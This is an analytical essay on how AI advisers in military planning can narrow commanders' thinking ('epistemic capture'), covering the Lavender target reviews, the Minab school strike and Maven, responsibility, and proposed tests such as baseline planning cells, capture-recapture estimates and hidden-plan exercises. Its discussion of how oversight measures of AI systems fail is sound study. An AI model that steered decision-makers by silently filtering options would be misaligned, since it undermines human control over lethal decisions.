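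The Israeli army disputed this account in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements.

The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but both could be partly true about the reviews, since an army can require independent examinations and then set a pace that makes them impossible. Records of how long reviewers took and how many names they rejected would help settle the question, but outsiders don't have those records.

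If Abraham's sources are right, reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would have taken only about 206 hours. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 misidentified people, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. In 20 seconds, a reviewer could reject a woman's name but could not reconstruct the evidence about a man, so approving his name did not give the reviewer control over the judgment that he was a militant.

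The officers who spoke to Abraham knew that they were rubber-stamping, so this was not epistemic capture either. People can lose control without being captured if they have too little time. Whoever accepted the error rate and set the pace had far more control over the outcome than the reviewers did.

If the army's account is right and its analysts used evidence from outside the database they were checking, the argument does not hold for them. Ji adds a complaint that applies under either account. Debates about human oversight usually concern the operator's judgement, but the person being judged also has an interest in being able to contest the result, which someone on a target list cannot do.

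### The decision to go to war

Decisions to start a war are rare, involve a handful of people and usually allow days or weeks for thought. That time can change which options are considered. In October 1962, when President Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba, his advisers spent much of the first day discussing air strikes, and the naval blockade he eventually chose gained support over the following days.

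Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI could improve leaders' judgement in a crisis by correcting misperceptions and helping them understand an adversary's fears. Søren Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers for a 2022 study and concluded that they make key planning decisions through professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Intuition is quick but has well-documented biases, and software that prompts commanders to consider what the enemy fears might catch some of those biases.

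Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh, also writing in 2024, raised the concern that AI could affect groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. If a general and a diplomat both prepared with the same AI adviser, the president would learn little from their agreement. Anyone with doubts would have to contradict both their colleagues and a system that everyone believes has read all the intelligence.

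These views partly concern different uses of AI. A leader who asks an AI system how the other side sees the crisis is looking for an alternative to their own framing, but a leader who asks what to do may be accepting the system's framing. No public evidence shows that AI advice has caused a government to go to war or stay out of one, so the disagreement rests on inferences from psychology and from other kinds of decisions.

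The argument about control seems strongest here. The most important alternative is often not to fight, and a leader who asks for military options may never be offered it, particularly by models that concede as rarely as those in *AI Arms and Influence*. Ji also warns that a probability or score can make a deeply uncertain future look settled. A president told that an invasion has a 70% chance of success may forget to ask what success would lead to.

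The case for rational deference is also weakest here. Raz held that authority is legitimate only over matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Going to war is plausibly a decision that leaders should make for themselves even when they have an excellent adviser, because citizens can vote out a leader who chose badly but have no comparable power over the software.

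### The September 2026 hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene.

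The concern extends beyond finding targets. Human Rights Watch's June briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), describes armed forces using AI in decisions about how much force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians. A witness had made a similar argument to Congress about health insurance, warning that people who review an AI system's refusals to pay for treatment could be "primed" to accept them (MedCity News, 2025).

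Oliverio's article links the warning about human approval to the strike on the girls' school in Minab. Three days after the hearing, US media reported Pentagon investigators' findings. According to a Chinese summary of that coverage, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), the site had once been military, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

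These findings come from officials speaking to reporters. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Accounts of AI's role have also shifted. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said the early speculation about AI was wrong. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but that is not a finding of the inquiry.

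People let a record go out of date, but software may also have recommended a target from it, and a person may then have approved the strike. In a letter to the Pentagon, the lawmakers Jacobs, Ansari and Crow asked whether Maven had identified the school and, if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" Even a yes would not show that the person had much control, because someone who checked the target against the main database could have found it listed as a military site. The analyst's note was stored elsewhere.

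The Pentagon's AI chief said in March that Maven had not only found targets in the Iran war but also identified which unit was best placed to strike and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Nobody has established publicly whether Maven identified a unit or generated courses of action for the Minab strike. Officials rarely confirm AI's role in a particular strike. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, they first did so in February 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify targets for US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That does not establish how well people checked the targets.

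### Who answers for an omission

When a commander loses some control to an AI adviser, the software does not become responsible in the commander's place, since nobody can punish it or demand an apology from it. Other people had earlier chances to prevent the omission, and each can be held responsible for what they could have done.

Lawyers generally judge commanders on the information available to them at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wanton destruction in northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that the military situation required it. This principle could almost completely excuse a commander captured by an AI adviser, because a plan the adviser never presented was not part of the information available to the commander.

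That would be too lenient if the commander had helped cause their own ignorance. The philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen because he hasn't read the medical journal that warned against it. He doesn't know the danger when he treats the baby, but he is to blame for not having read the journal. A commander may also be to blame for having stopped asking questions months earlier, for setting a deadline that left no time for them, or for never telling the adviser what the operation was for. It would be unfair to blame the commander for missing an analyst's note in a database that the headquarters had no reason to know about.

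The supplier is responsible for what its software does with the information it receives. If the developers in the rocket example chose the weights, they bear much of the responsibility for Plan E's disappearance, particularly if they didn't tell the customer. Responsibility is harder to assign in the Minab case. According to 凤凰网, Palantir's spokesperson said the company is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for identifying gaps in the intelligence. A company can reasonably decline to vouch for records it doesn't own, but if its users believe the product checks those records, it should correct that belief. No public evidence shows whether Palantir knew of any such belief.

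Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes further and asks companies to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Companies that kept supplying it would then be responsible for supplying the system at all, however carefully they built it.

On the facts reported so far, the institution bears most of the responsibility for Minab. It kept the old record, left the two systems unconnected and set the campaign's pace. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the strike with two in Afghanistan that happened before language models had any part in targeting: one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

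The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked to prevent such mistakes. Its inspector general reported in May that the department no longer had the "personnel and capabilities" to meet its legal duties on civilian harm, according to a letter from the lawmakers Crow and Warren (2026). Senator Mark Kelly told Admiral Cooper that, as he understood it, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Kelly's office). Nobody has shown that a larger team would have found the analyst's note, but one person would have had little chance of checking thousands of targets.

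When an institution is blamed, nobody in it may be held responsible. An official told Egypt Independent that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers, and people in each layer can blame another. Clearer rules might help. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons did not settle how to govern software that only advises, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes an attempt to cover such systems too. A letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asks Congress to guarantee operators "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". That would have helped a Lavender reviewer who had 20 seconds per name. It might not help a captured general, who could have a month and every file in the building and still only compare ways to reopen the port, without asking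 whether reopening it is the right goal.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that searches all the databases might well have found the 2019 note. Such software may also encourage staff to assume it will flag anything out of date, as some reportedly assumed Maven would before the strike.

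## How capture could be detected

An inspector visiting the headquarters in the port example would probably find nothing wrong. The general has read the file, questioned the staff and moved a battalion, and every distance and tide in Plan B is correct. To detect epistemic capture, the inspector would have to find out which plans and goals never came up, but the records of a decision mostly cover the ones that did.

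### Why accuracy, trust and override rates miss it

Armed forces often judge an AI system by its accuracy. This works for software that identifies tanks, because someone can compare the answer with the image. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, explains why it works much less well for plans. A plan may fail even though it was the best available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. An accuracy check also covers only the plans under consideration.

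Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether capture has occurred. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident even as they missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose them. Low trust doesn't rule out capture either, since a general can distrust all three plans an AI adviser offers and still not think of a fourth.

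The override rate is the share of recommendations that people reject or change. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI tools that help people find homes, treats "meaningful overrides" as a sign of a healthy product. But the rate covers only people's responses to the options they were shown. The commander in the rocket example raised it by choosing B over A, even though the best plan was missing from the list, so a high rate doesn't show that the lists were complete. A low rate is also ambiguous, because people have little reason to override a good adviser.

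*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. It recommends also recording why people rejected an output and how long they spent on it, and reviewing individual cases. These checks would expose rubber-stamping, but a reviewer who reads only the case file will see the same three plans the general saw.

Measuring mental effort directly wouldn't solve the problem. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose tracking users' eye movements, pupil size and brain activity. They acknowledge that someone whose gaze jumps around the screen may be analysing the evidence or may just be confused. Even a perfect measure of effort would give a high score to a general who thought hard about the AI's options A, B and C but never considered whether there were others.

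These measures are popular partly because they are easy to collect. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), experiments on oversight mostly give people artificial checking tasks and rely on proxy measures. Because these tasks give people something to check, they can't easily test whether people notice when something is missing.

### Planning the same mission without the adviser

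The most direct test is to compare the main staff's work with that of a small planning cell that has no access to the AI adviser or its summaries. The cell gets the same order and intelligence reports as the main staff. It writes its own restated mission, options and criteria, and hands them over before seeing the staff's work. The comparison should start with the missions, because a difference there can explain most of the differences in the plans.

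If the cell has a workable option that the briefing lacks, that is a bad sign, but it shows only an omission. To test for capture, someone has to show the general the missing option and ask why it wasn't considered. A specific reason, such as a road that floods, suggests that the staff framed the decision themselves, while an appeal to a mission that nobody can justify suggests capture.

The test mainly takes planners' time. Three officers working for two days would use six officer-days per mission, so a headquarters might test one mission in ten, chosen at random.

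Comparison with the baseline can miss capture or falsely suggest it. Unaided planners overlook things too, so two matching lists may both leave out the harbour. Planners who have used the adviser for years may also have picked up its habits, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces. But a cell that feels it has to justify its existence may pad its list with poor plans.

The DASH experiments and Kim, Lin and Wu's trial with MBA students show that such comparisons are practical, but neither was designed to detect capture. Using a baseline to look for capture in a working headquarters is still only a proposal. A staff that follows human-first order, framing the problem before it sees the adviser's version, also produces a small baseline, though its members know that version is coming.

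### Estimating how many options nobody found

Two separate cells make it possible to estimate how many options both missed. The method comes from ecology. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch carry marks. If most do, there are probably few animals left to find. In 1930 Frederick Lincoln used this reasoning to estimate the number of waterfowl from returned leg bands.

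Software engineers apply the same idea to faults, treating each inspector's list as a catch. This can help them decide whether to keep inspecting, as *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) used repetition among 1,368 ideas for innovations to estimate how many distinct ideas existed, which was about 1,000 for the narrowest subject and more than 2,000 for the broader ones. Applying the method to military plans is not an established practice and serves here only as an illustration.

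Suppose one cell finds eight options and the other finds six, with four in common. The first cell has found four of the second cell's six options, or two-thirds. If it has also found two-thirds of all the options that exist, the total is 8 ÷ 2/3 = 12. The cells have found ten different options between them, so about two remain unseen.

With such small numbers, the estimate depends heavily on the overlap:

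| Options in common | Different options found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The Chapman formula, which corrects for small samples, lowers the estimate only slightly, from 12 to (9 × 7 ÷ 5) − 1 = 11.6. It can't fix disagreements about what counts as the same option. If an officer decides that a night landing and a dawn landing are different plans, the overlap may fall from four to three, which would raise the estimated number of unseen options from two to five. Software inspectors also rely on human judgement to match faults. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that when Eick and colleagues introduced the method to software inspection, they used 13 review sessions for which nobody knew the true number of faults.

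The estimate is too low if both cells use the same AI model. Suppose there are 12 options, and the model suggests the same ones to both cells, so that all six of the second cell's options are among the first cell's eight. The formula gives 8 × 6 ÷ 6 = 8. The cells have found eight options, so they conclude that they have found them all, but they have missed four.

Public health researchers have the same problem when they count people who are hard to find. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that if people who appear in one survey are more likely to appear in another, the method underestimates how many people neither survey reached. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* adds that checking whether two sources depend on each other requires at least one more source. A headquarters would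 therefore need a third cell, preferably one that uses no AI. Officers who attended the same staff college are not fully independent either, so even an estimate from cells without AI is probably a minimum. If the cells instead divide the work, with one looking at sea routes and the other at land routes, their findings will overlap little and the estimate will be too high.

The calculation leaves out some options. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), which applied a similar method to AI-generated ideas, notes that the method estimates only how many ideas a particular technique could find, not how many exist. If both cells think the mission is to reopen the port, they may correctly estimate that two more ways of reopening it remain, but that estimate excludes options that leave the port closed. The unseen options may also be worthless. Kornish and Ulrich found that the ideas least like the others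 were not generally the most valuable.

### Recording who proposed what

A log can show whether the people in a headquarters still contribute to the framing. For each option, each scoring criterion and each sentence of the restated mission, the staff note who or what proposed it first, and when. It is a bad sign if, over many operations, the missions and criteria all come from the adviser while officers only adjust the timings, or if officers' ideas appear in the log but never in the briefing.

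The staff must keep this log as they work, because people soon forget where ideas came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each solution. Participants did each step either alone or with a chatbot, and a week later they had to say where the ideas and sentences had come from. If the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than if the person had done both alone. At those odds, someone who would be right 95% of the time about wholly unaided work would be right only about half the time about this mixed work. People also overestimated how accurate their memories were.

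In staff work, an adviser often suggests a plan that officers then write up. A general who asks a month later whose idea the plan was may get a sincere but wrong answer.

Software can log its own suggestions automatically, but someone has to write down what officers say aloud, and the officers may find this intrusive. Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, an existing tool that keeps such a log for writers, but using one to look for capture in a headquarters is only a proposal.

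The first name in the log is not always an idea's source. An officer may propose something the adviser suggested last month, and the adviser may propose something because of how an officer worded the request. Even if the log is full of the adviser's ideas, the general may have considered serious alternatives to each one, which would be influence rather than capture.

### Changing the model or the wording

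A staff can also test the AI's advice by changing the model and the wording of the mission. They should first repeat the original request unchanged, to see how much the answers vary by chance. Then they try another company's model, and finally reword the mission to state its purpose, such as "get food into the city within ten days". If the reworded mission produces a kind of plan that nobody had considered, the original wording was limiting the search.

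The test takes minutes to run, and an officer needs perhaps an hour to sort the results. Secure networks may offer only one model, although NATO's version of Maven can run several. Finding a useful new wording is harder, because a captured staff might only change "reopen the port" to "restore access to the port". The new wording should come from someone outside the staff or from the higher headquarters' written account of the operation's purpose.

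Agreement between models is weak evidence that the list is complete. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The models also produced many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier, and changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of the answers. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and findings about metaphors may not apply to military plans. Still, the result suggests that rewording a request can bring out alternatives that a model seldom offers by default.

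The number of plans from each run would be a poor measure of their variety. In an experiment with an older model, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) found that only 200 of 4,000 ideas weren't near-duplicates. A better measure is the effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each type's share of the plans. Political scientists have used this formula since 1979 to count the parties in a parliament without giving tiny parties the same weight as large ones, and ecologists use it for species. Applying it to military plans here is again an illustration.

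Suppose an adviser produces 30 plans, of which 27 are variants of an air attack on the headland and the other three are each a different type. The shares are 0.9 for the air attacks and about 0.033 for each of the others. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.813, and 1 ÷ 0.813 is about 1.2, so the 30 plans are only slightly more varied than a single plan. Plans A, B and C in the port example are all different types, so they count as 3.

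The result depends on who sorts the plans. An officer who treated every change of aircraft or timing as a new type could count all 30 as different. Leaving the sorting to software doesn't remove the problem. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used two automatic measures to compare ideas from GPT-4o with ideas from people. GPT-4o's ideas were about half as varied as people's on one measure and about 60% as varied on the other. But such measures can confuse differences in wording with differences in meaning, according to the paper.

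The figure also doesn't measure fit, since the list that scores 1.2 might include the fishing harbour, which A, B and C leave out. Staffs can calculate the figure from any list, but no one has established how low it must be to indicate capture.

### Hiding a good plan in an exercise

In an exercise, the organisers can work out a strong plan beforehand, make sure the adviser doesn't offer it, and give the staff everything they need to find it themselves. If the staff don't find it, the organisers give increasingly strong hints. If the missing plan uses a fishing harbour, for example, the organisers might first ask whether there are any other options, then ask what the port is for, and finally point to the harbour on the map. The more help the staff need, the closer they are to capture. The worst result is that they see the harbour and dismiss it, but can't explain why.

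This test comes closest to the working definition because it checks whether people can produce a rival frame and whether they notice that they need one. It is also hard to run. The organisers need a realistic scenario and control over the adviser's output, and if they repeat the test often, officers will start looking for the hidden plan. Officers who know a plan may be hidden may also be more alert in exercises than in their normal work. The test is unsuitable for real operations, where hiding a good plan could get people killed.

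A second staff must do the same exercise without the adviser, because a staff might miss the plan even without it. The War College game in which nobody mentioned Taiwan was an accidental version of this test, but it had no second staff for comparison.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reprinted 2012) describes the closest deliberate trial, which did not involve AI. Experienced mechanics saw a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". They estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each branch. Other mechanics saw a version with three branches missing. They should have moved the missing breakdowns into "all other problems", but people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out. Expertise alone may therefore not protect a staff from an incomplete list.

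*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a related form of training, in which people who oversee AI practise on cases where its answer is known to be wrong. This teaches them to catch a bad recommendation, whereas a hidden plan tests whether they look for options the AI has not shown them. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the hidden-plan test with a military staff and an AI adviser.

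### Asking what would make the plan wrong

The quickest test takes about ten minutes. Before approving a plan, the general puts away the slides and says what would make the plan the wrong choice, without help from the staff or the adviser. Someone writes the answer down and compares it with the adviser's list of risks.

A general who mentions only bad weather, late minesweepers and stronger defences has described ways Plan B could fail to reopen the port. One who says, "It would be wrong if we could land the food somewhere else," is framing the decision more broadly than the plan does. An answer that repeats the risks the adviser listed, in the same order and almost the same words, is a worse sign.

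Pfaff cites five questions from the philosopher Douglas Walton that could help someone assess the answer. Could other actions achieve the goal? Is the chosen action the best of them? Do other goals deserve consideration? Is the goal achievable? Would achieving it have consequences that matter? A general could use Plan B's risk list to answer the question about achievability, but probably not the one about other goals.

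A single answer is weak evidence, because a general may be too tired to put a sound objection into words, or may recite rehearsed objections without believing them. If the question comes before every decision, staff will start preparing the answer, perhaps with the AI adviser's help. This method of detecting capture is also only a proposal.

### A French self-test

souveraine.tech's *La capture silencieuse* ("Silent capture"), a French paper from 2026 about the spread of a targeting platform through a multinational command, asks staffs five questions:

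1. Do officers judge a system's military value mainly by how smooth its interface is?
2. Could the staff plan a complex manoeuvre on a paper map in under thirty minutes if the system were unavailable?
3. Does the screen's refresh rate set the pace of decisions more than strategic goals do?
4. Could the organisation move to another platform within six months without a significant operational loss?
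5. Do people feel relieved that the system would "share" responsibility for a failure?

According to the paper, three or more "yes" answers prove capture. This scoring doesn't work, because "yes" is the healthy answer to the second and fourth questions. A staff with only healthy answers would already have two "yes" answers, and one unhealthy "yes" would bring it to three. A staff that judges software by its interface, can't use a paper map, can't change platforms and feels relieved to share the blame would give four unhealthy answers but pass, because only two of them are "yes". Counting unhealthy answers would fix this, although the paper contains no evidence for any particular threshold.

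The questions also measure dependence more than epistemic capture as defined here, and people who haven't noticed their own capture can't reliably report it. The question about the paper map is the most useful because a headquarters can turn it into a drill, and the paper recommends regular exercises without the system. A staff that fails the drill has lost a skill, but a staff that passes may still be captured, because it can plan the reopening of the port quickly on paper without considering whether reopening the port is the right goal.

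The paper also recommends regular audits of what a system represents and what it ignores. Auditors could learn a lot without watching anyone make a decision. An audit of COA-GPT, for example, would have shown that it had no category for civilians. But auditors would need access to the software's categories, which a supplier may not want to give.

### Pfaff's measures of fit

Pfaff proposes judging the people and the software together, by how well they fit the environment they work in. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a shorter commentary, describes three kinds of fit:

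- Representational fit is how accurately and intelligibly the system presents relevant information, at a reasonable cost.
- Inferential fit is whether people and software together produce plausible, coherent explanations that suit the situation and help someone act.
- Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to suitable, timely decisions, and whether feedback leads people and software to revise their picture and reconsider alternatives.

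Commanders and staffs would score all three in every decision cycle and watch for trends. The monograph breaks them down into 13 measures. One, "reassessment capacity", covers whether the system generates alternative courses of action and weighs competing goals, which accuracy scores don't measure. A falling score could be a sign that a headquarters' thinking no longer matched events.

The people giving the scores may be captured themselves, which makes the measures less reliable for detecting capture. Staff who believe the mission is to reopen the port will find Plan B coherent and well suited to the situation. An outside team could do the scoring, but that would cost more. Pfaff acknowledges that one measure, how well an explanation supports action, may be subjective because it depends on how much risk the commander will accept. The monograph gives reasons for the measures but doesn't report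 any test of them.

One of Pfaff's measures scores how well a system detects anomalies, partly by comparing those it found with those it missed. A similar score for courses of action would show what share of the good plans reached the general. But someone would first have to list the good plans without relying on the adviser, so the headquarters would still need an independent baseline.

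## What might prevent or reverse capture

A headquarters' own list of good plans can help prevent capture as well as test the adviser. If people write even a rough list before they see any advice, they have their own frame, and the adviser's is less likely to replace it. No published experiment seems to have tried to prevent epistemic capture itself, so the case for each measure rests mainly on studies of how people take advice.

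### Defining the problem first

To follow human-first order in the port example, three officers might each spend an hour writing down the purpose of the operation and two or three ways to carry it out before anyone uses the software.

Order matters because early information affects how people interpret what comes later. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of a product swayed people more when they read it before other users' reviews than when they read it afterwards. The reviews had the same influence in either position. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged criminal defendants, and wrong AI support distorted their judgements most when it came first. Physicians as well as laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation they had seen first, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from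 Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

In those studies, people made judgements about a question somebody else had set. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people a task closer to planning, which was to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas first. The ideas of people who started alone overlapped less with the AI's (0.65 against 0.90 on the study's measure). They also produced more ideas, 5.6 on average against 3.9, though this difference could be due to chance. Their lists were no more varied, and they took about 24% longer. Starting alone therefore preserved people's own ideas without clearly widening the range, and having some ideas of one's own matters more for preventing capture than having a wider range.

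The best evidence about framing is still the experiment with MBA students, whose strategic focus suffered only if AI had helped with the diagnosis.

People can form their own opinion before seeing an AI's without losing much accuracy. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* reports that, among 70 clinicians, accuracy was 85% when the AI gave the first opinion, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources alone. But clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, according to the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*. The AI then tended to echo them, even though it was instructed to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors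 in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. Staff who want a second opinion should therefore not give the AI their own work until it has produced its answer.

People can still be swayed by an AI adviser after writing down their own judgement. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) first made their own estimates, then moved on average about halfway towards the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate. They moved further under time pressure. Experts can also ignore good advice once they have committed to a judgement, as radiologists did in studies that Le, Miller and colleagues review. A first judgement may itself come from earlier work with the adviser, as Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces showed.

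A staff would probably do best to write down the purpose and some rough options, then turn to the AI adviser before anyone has spent two days on a plan. Reicherts, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested an AI system that builds on an investor's own written plan. It fitted people's thinking better than a system that made recommendations and led to slightly better outcomes, but people had to write out their reasoning. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) adds that suggestions that come too late are hard to accommodate because people have already "settled" on what to do.

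This measure could become routine. Officers who know that a polished mission statement will arrive in an hour may write "restore access to the port" without much thought. If the officers' version hasn't changed a single plan in a year, the exercise is probably a formality.

### Teaching people to look for missing options

A strategic framework can help people notice that a kind of option is missing. INSEAD researchers tested this in *Discovering Alternative Strategies*, using four randomised experiments with 1,033 MBA students and executives and 1,000 managers. They attribute the benefit to "seeing" (making the relevant dimensions of a choice visible) and "combining" (organising those dimensions into mutually exclusive alternatives).

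An invented grid for the port example shows how the two work together. Its rows and columns are the dimensions, and each cell is a different kind of plan.

| Where the food comes ashore | Defeat the guns | Stay out of their sight or range | Negotiate safe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main port | Plans A and B | Plan C | |
| Fishing harbour | | | |
| Airfield | | | |

All three of the adviser's plans are in the top row, and the general can see the empty rows without knowing anything about fishing harbours.

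But in the same experiments, frameworks also made different people's alternatives more alike, and helped less when people divided their attention between several. An army that taught every officer the same framework could therefore end up with thousands of officers who overlook the same things. Giving each planner only one framework, and varying it between planners, might avoid both problems, though nobody has reported testing this.

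A framework also depends on who draws it, and a captured staff might label the rows with the port's three piers. In *Frameworks and strategic decision-making*, Kim and Wu (2026) registered a further trial with 1,000 participants to compare an integrated framework with a words-only version, a well-known framework named after the strategist Igor Ansoff, and no framework. One outcome is the share of options in which the company continues its current strategy instead of leaving or expanding, the business equivalent of plans that all reopen the port.

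This kind of training takes hours and few staff. It becomes less effective when people fill the empty cells with plans they don't believe in, which makes the grid look complete.

### Planning without the adviser, and recovering from capture

Regular planning without AI is meant to keep staff able to produce a rival frame, since they may lose skills they don't use. If each exercise took twelve planners a five-day week, four a year would take 240 officer-days, roughly one officer's working year. A large headquarters could spare that time, but it would be a lot for a small one. Nobody knows whether four exercises a year would be enough, and one in which the staff reuse last year's mission statement would preserve very little skill.

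Reversing capture is harder than preventing it, because captured people have no reason to think they need help. Taking the software away may not be enough, because the AI's bias persisted in Vicente and Matute's study. A staff could spend a week planning on paper and still use the adviser's three criteria.

Outsiders seem more promising. A planner from another headquarters does not have to overcome a year of habit to ask why the mission is to reopen the port, but loses that advantage after staying for a year. If a review shows the general a good plan that the adviser left out, the general also has a concrete reason to ask what else is missing. No published trial has tested either measure in a headquarters.

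### An adviser that doesn't recommend

The designers of an adviser can also leave more of the thinking to its users. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most AI advice resembles Bluster's, and that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer even if it comes with an explanation. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", works like Prudence. Miller intends it for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to explore, like the general's.

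Tests of the idea have had conflicting results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to classify house prices as low, medium or high. The AI's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. People who saw only a recommendation with its evidence agreed with the wrong predictions 74% of the time, compared with 53% for those who saw evidence about all three prices but no recommendation. The second group also disagreed with correct predictions slightly more often (24% against 18%). Both groups took about 18 minutes. Evidence can also mislead. For one house it pointed strongly to the wrong price, which all the participants chose.

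Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues found a larger benefit in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). They asked 450 people to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and pick the German law each post broke. When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw arguments for and against several laws chose correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw one suggested law. When the AI was right, the figures were 82% and 87%, and the people who saw arguments took longer (a median of 236 seconds against 204).

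The slower design, which presents arguments for and against, raises the share of correct choices by 28 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 4.7 points when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the two designs do equally well when 28*e* = 4.7(1 − *e*), so *e* is roughly 14%. Above that error rate, the slower design produces more correct choices. The 4.7-point loss could be due to chance, in which case the threshold would be lower.

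*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a contrary result. In the experiment, 375 people estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. Evidence for and against did not significantly improve their estimates, and they took about ten seconds longer per stranger than with a bare recommendation. One likely reason is that people had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% did so every time, whereas Le and colleagues showed it to everyone. When asked how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the stranger, such as age or education, while those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. So even an AI system that recommends nothing may reduce how much people think for themselves.

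All three experiments fixed the options in advance, so they provide little evidence about option filtering. A general who brings Prudence three ways to reopen the port will get good evidence about those three, but not about whether to do something other than reopen the port. The design protects people who already have a rival plan in mind, so it works best after human-first order and is a poor substitute for it.

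### When help makes a bias worse

Withholding the answer is not always the better design. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested AI help with familiar biases on 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Some people received advice from Google's Gemini by default, while others received a version that encouraged reflection without giving answers.

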